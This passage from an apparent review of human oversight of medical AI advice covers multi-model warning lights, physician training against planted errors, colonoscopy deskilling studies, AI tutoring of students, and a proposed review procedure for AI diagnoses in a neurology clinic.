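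Errors were easier for the traffic light to catch in this trial than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted them and the three checking models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Zöller, Berger and colleagues found that models tended to agree with each other when they were wrong, so the checking models would often share an error that a model made on its own. If a patient's notes leave out that a headache began suddenly, ChatGPT may call a bleed a migraine, and three other models reading the same notes may well agree, so the light would be green.

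A green light on a wrong answer can be worse than no light because it gives the clinician a reason to stop checking. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and clinicians catch 50 of them without any warning. With the traffic light, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green. The result depends on how many errors the checking models share:

| Errors the checking models share | Marked red | Marked green | Caught by clinicians |
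| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 74 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 38 |

With these invented figures, the light does harm once the checking models share more than half of the errors. A clinic can measure this overlap by running all the models on past patients whose diagnoses it now knows.

Another weakness is that averaging the ratings gives little weight to a problem that only one model detects. If two models rate an answer at 90% and the third at 30%, the average is still 70%. Showing the lowest rating instead would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

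False alarms matter more in practice than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the light turns red for 5% of the right ones, it will give about 48 false alarms and at most 50 true ones. Each false alarm may lead a clinician to reject good advice.

### Training

The planted-error trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether its course on AI had helped. The trained physicians lost 14 points to the planted errors, and untrained physicians might have lost more, say 25, or the same. The nudge trial has the same limit, since its registration required every participant to have at least 10 hours of training.

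Teachers are trying shorter courses too. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which internal medicine residents ask a model a clinical question, then check whether the answer is consistent, whether outside sources support it and whether it fits the patient. They also learn to check more carefully when the risk is higher. For example, the dose of an anti-seizure drug needs more checking than a reworded clinic letter. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limitations with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

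These are sensible habits to teach, but doctors looking for errors in a workshop know there are probably some to find, while on a ward they may meet an error after dozens of recommendations that seemed fine. A better test would randomly assign doctors to a course or no course, wait a few months, then give them mostly sound advice with an occasional planted error. It would also need to count how often they rejected correct advice, since a course that taught only suspicion could make them less accurate overall.

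### Whether reviewers stay able to review

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling (losing a skill through lack of practice) from "upskilling inhibition" (never acquiring it because the AI did the work). Their systematic review found 22 papers, mostly interviews, opinion pieces and conceptual articles. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study.

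The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software is not a language model, and finding a growth is very different from working out why a leg is weak.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI software on some days and not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age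 and sex.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers reported the percentage of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

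| | Before AI | AI in use | AI switched off on some days | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' 25.3% adenoma detection rate with AI is a reason to doubt that lost skill explains everything. In earlier randomised trials, this kind of software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. But the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the AI than they had before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Deskilling could lower detection both with and without AI, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

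Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

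Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that the doctors had built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. If so, they could still recognise an adenoma but were not looking as hard. This is no better for the patient, but attention should be easier to restore than ability.

The Norwegian results fit this explanation, since detection was close to its original level once the AI was no longer in use, but they don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also did not find more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

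Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

### When AI helps people learn

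Trainees may gain skill from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software to those who had learned without it. The doctors trained with the software later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have accounted for much of the difference.

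In Norway, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate was still higher after they stopped using the AI (36.3%) than at the start (31.9%). That gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. Some of these doctors also did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

The way an AI responds to a learner may matter more than whether the learner has one. Bihorac describes a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues, who randomly assigned 496 fourth-year medical students in China to different kinds of help with difficult cases. Some students could ask an AI for the answer. Others had an AI that only prompted them to think aloud about the case. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, each student tried one difficult case alone:

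| Help during practice | Right diagnosis a week later |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning prompts alone at the start | 24.6% |
| AI answers available from the start | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

Students who could ask for answers did no worse than those who worked alone, which is some evidence against the idea that answers stop people learning. Students given prompts seem to have done better than either group. The analysis left out 107 of the students, more than a fifth, and performance on one case a week later is weak evidence of how good a doctor someone will become.

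A prompting tool might have a neurology trainee identify which finding suggests ALS and interpret the drooping eyelids. A tool for a busy clinic would also need to provide the answer, but it could do so after the trainee replies.

None of these studies measured skill at the neurologic examination, which is the skill neurologists most need to keep. A neurologist who expects an MRI and a model to provide the diagnosis may test reflexes less carefully, and the model's recommendation will then be based on less accurate findings. These errors would be hard to notice because the record would look complete.

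Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMCNews that he wants physicians to keep their skills because AI tools are not always available. He notes that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months, and suggests that AI tools periodically test or coach their users. Some skills can safely be lost, and Wachter doesn't mind that he can no longer read a map. For a neurologist, the skills worth testing are those needed to examine a patient, recognise an emergency and tell when the model is wrong.

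### A review procedure for a neurology clinic

The procedure below is for a clinic where a model suggests diagnoses and treatments and a neurologist decides. "Tested" means researchers have tried the step in neurology, and "tested elsewhere" means they have tried it in another specialty, with another kind of AI, or on mixed medical cases. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Status | Evidence so far |
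| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Before using the model, run it on past patients and compare its answers with neurologists' answers | Tested | Studies of seizures compared models and neurologists on the same cases, but did not test whether this makes a clinic safer |
| 2. Examine the patient and record the findings and a first opinion before opening the model's answer | Tested elsewhere | No gain in accuracy with heart sounds |
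| 3. Give the model the findings but not the opinion | Tested elsewhere | GPT-4 repeated clinicians' diagnoses far more often when it saw them |
| 4. Show a warning when other models rate the answer as doubtful | Tested elsewhere | Scores rose by 7.6 points with planted errors; errors that models share remain a problem |
| 5. Compare the model's reasons with the record, and look for important findings it left out | Untested | Can reveal invented or ignored findings |
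| 6. If the neurologist and the model still disagree about a serious decision, ask a second neurologist to judge the case independently | Tested elsewhere | Beat a majority vote of three people on existing datasets, but not the machine alone |
| 7. Send a random sample of cases where they agree to a second neurologist too | Untested | Could reveal errors that the neurologist and the model share |
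| 8. Have neurologists handle some cases without the model, and test them twice a year on stored cases with planted errors | Untested | Pilots take similar tests; the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether skill fades |

Steps 1 and 3 take clinicians little time and are the easiest to justify. Step 2 is worth trying despite the disappointing heart-sound result, because the clinic needs the first opinions to learn whether review improves on the model. If several months of records show that it does not, the clinic should change the procedure or stop reviewing that kind of decision.

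Steps 6 and 7 require a second neurologist, the scarcest resource. Suppose a clinic receives 400 recommendations a month from the model, the neurologist seriously disagrees with about 20, and the clinic also samples 5% of the other 380. A second neurologist would then review 39 cases a month, which would take six and a half hours at ten minutes each.

The planted errors in step 8 should appear only in stored cases, never in advice about a current patient. If a neurologist first answers 20 such cases correctly and then keeps the right answer in 13 after seeing the wrong advice, the retention rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43–82%. Pooling the answers of ten neurologists with the same result would narrow the interval to about 58–71%. A clinic could use the pooled rate to compare two versions of its warning system, but it should not rank its doctors by their individual scores,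 which are less precise.

The procedure is too slow for a suspected stroke. In that case, the first opinion might be a single line, such as "clot likely, no blood on CT, give t-PA", and if the decision is clear, the clinician should not delay treatment to consult a model or a second neurologist. The clinic can do the remaining checks afterwards, which is too late to help that patient but may keep a mistake from being repeated with later patients.
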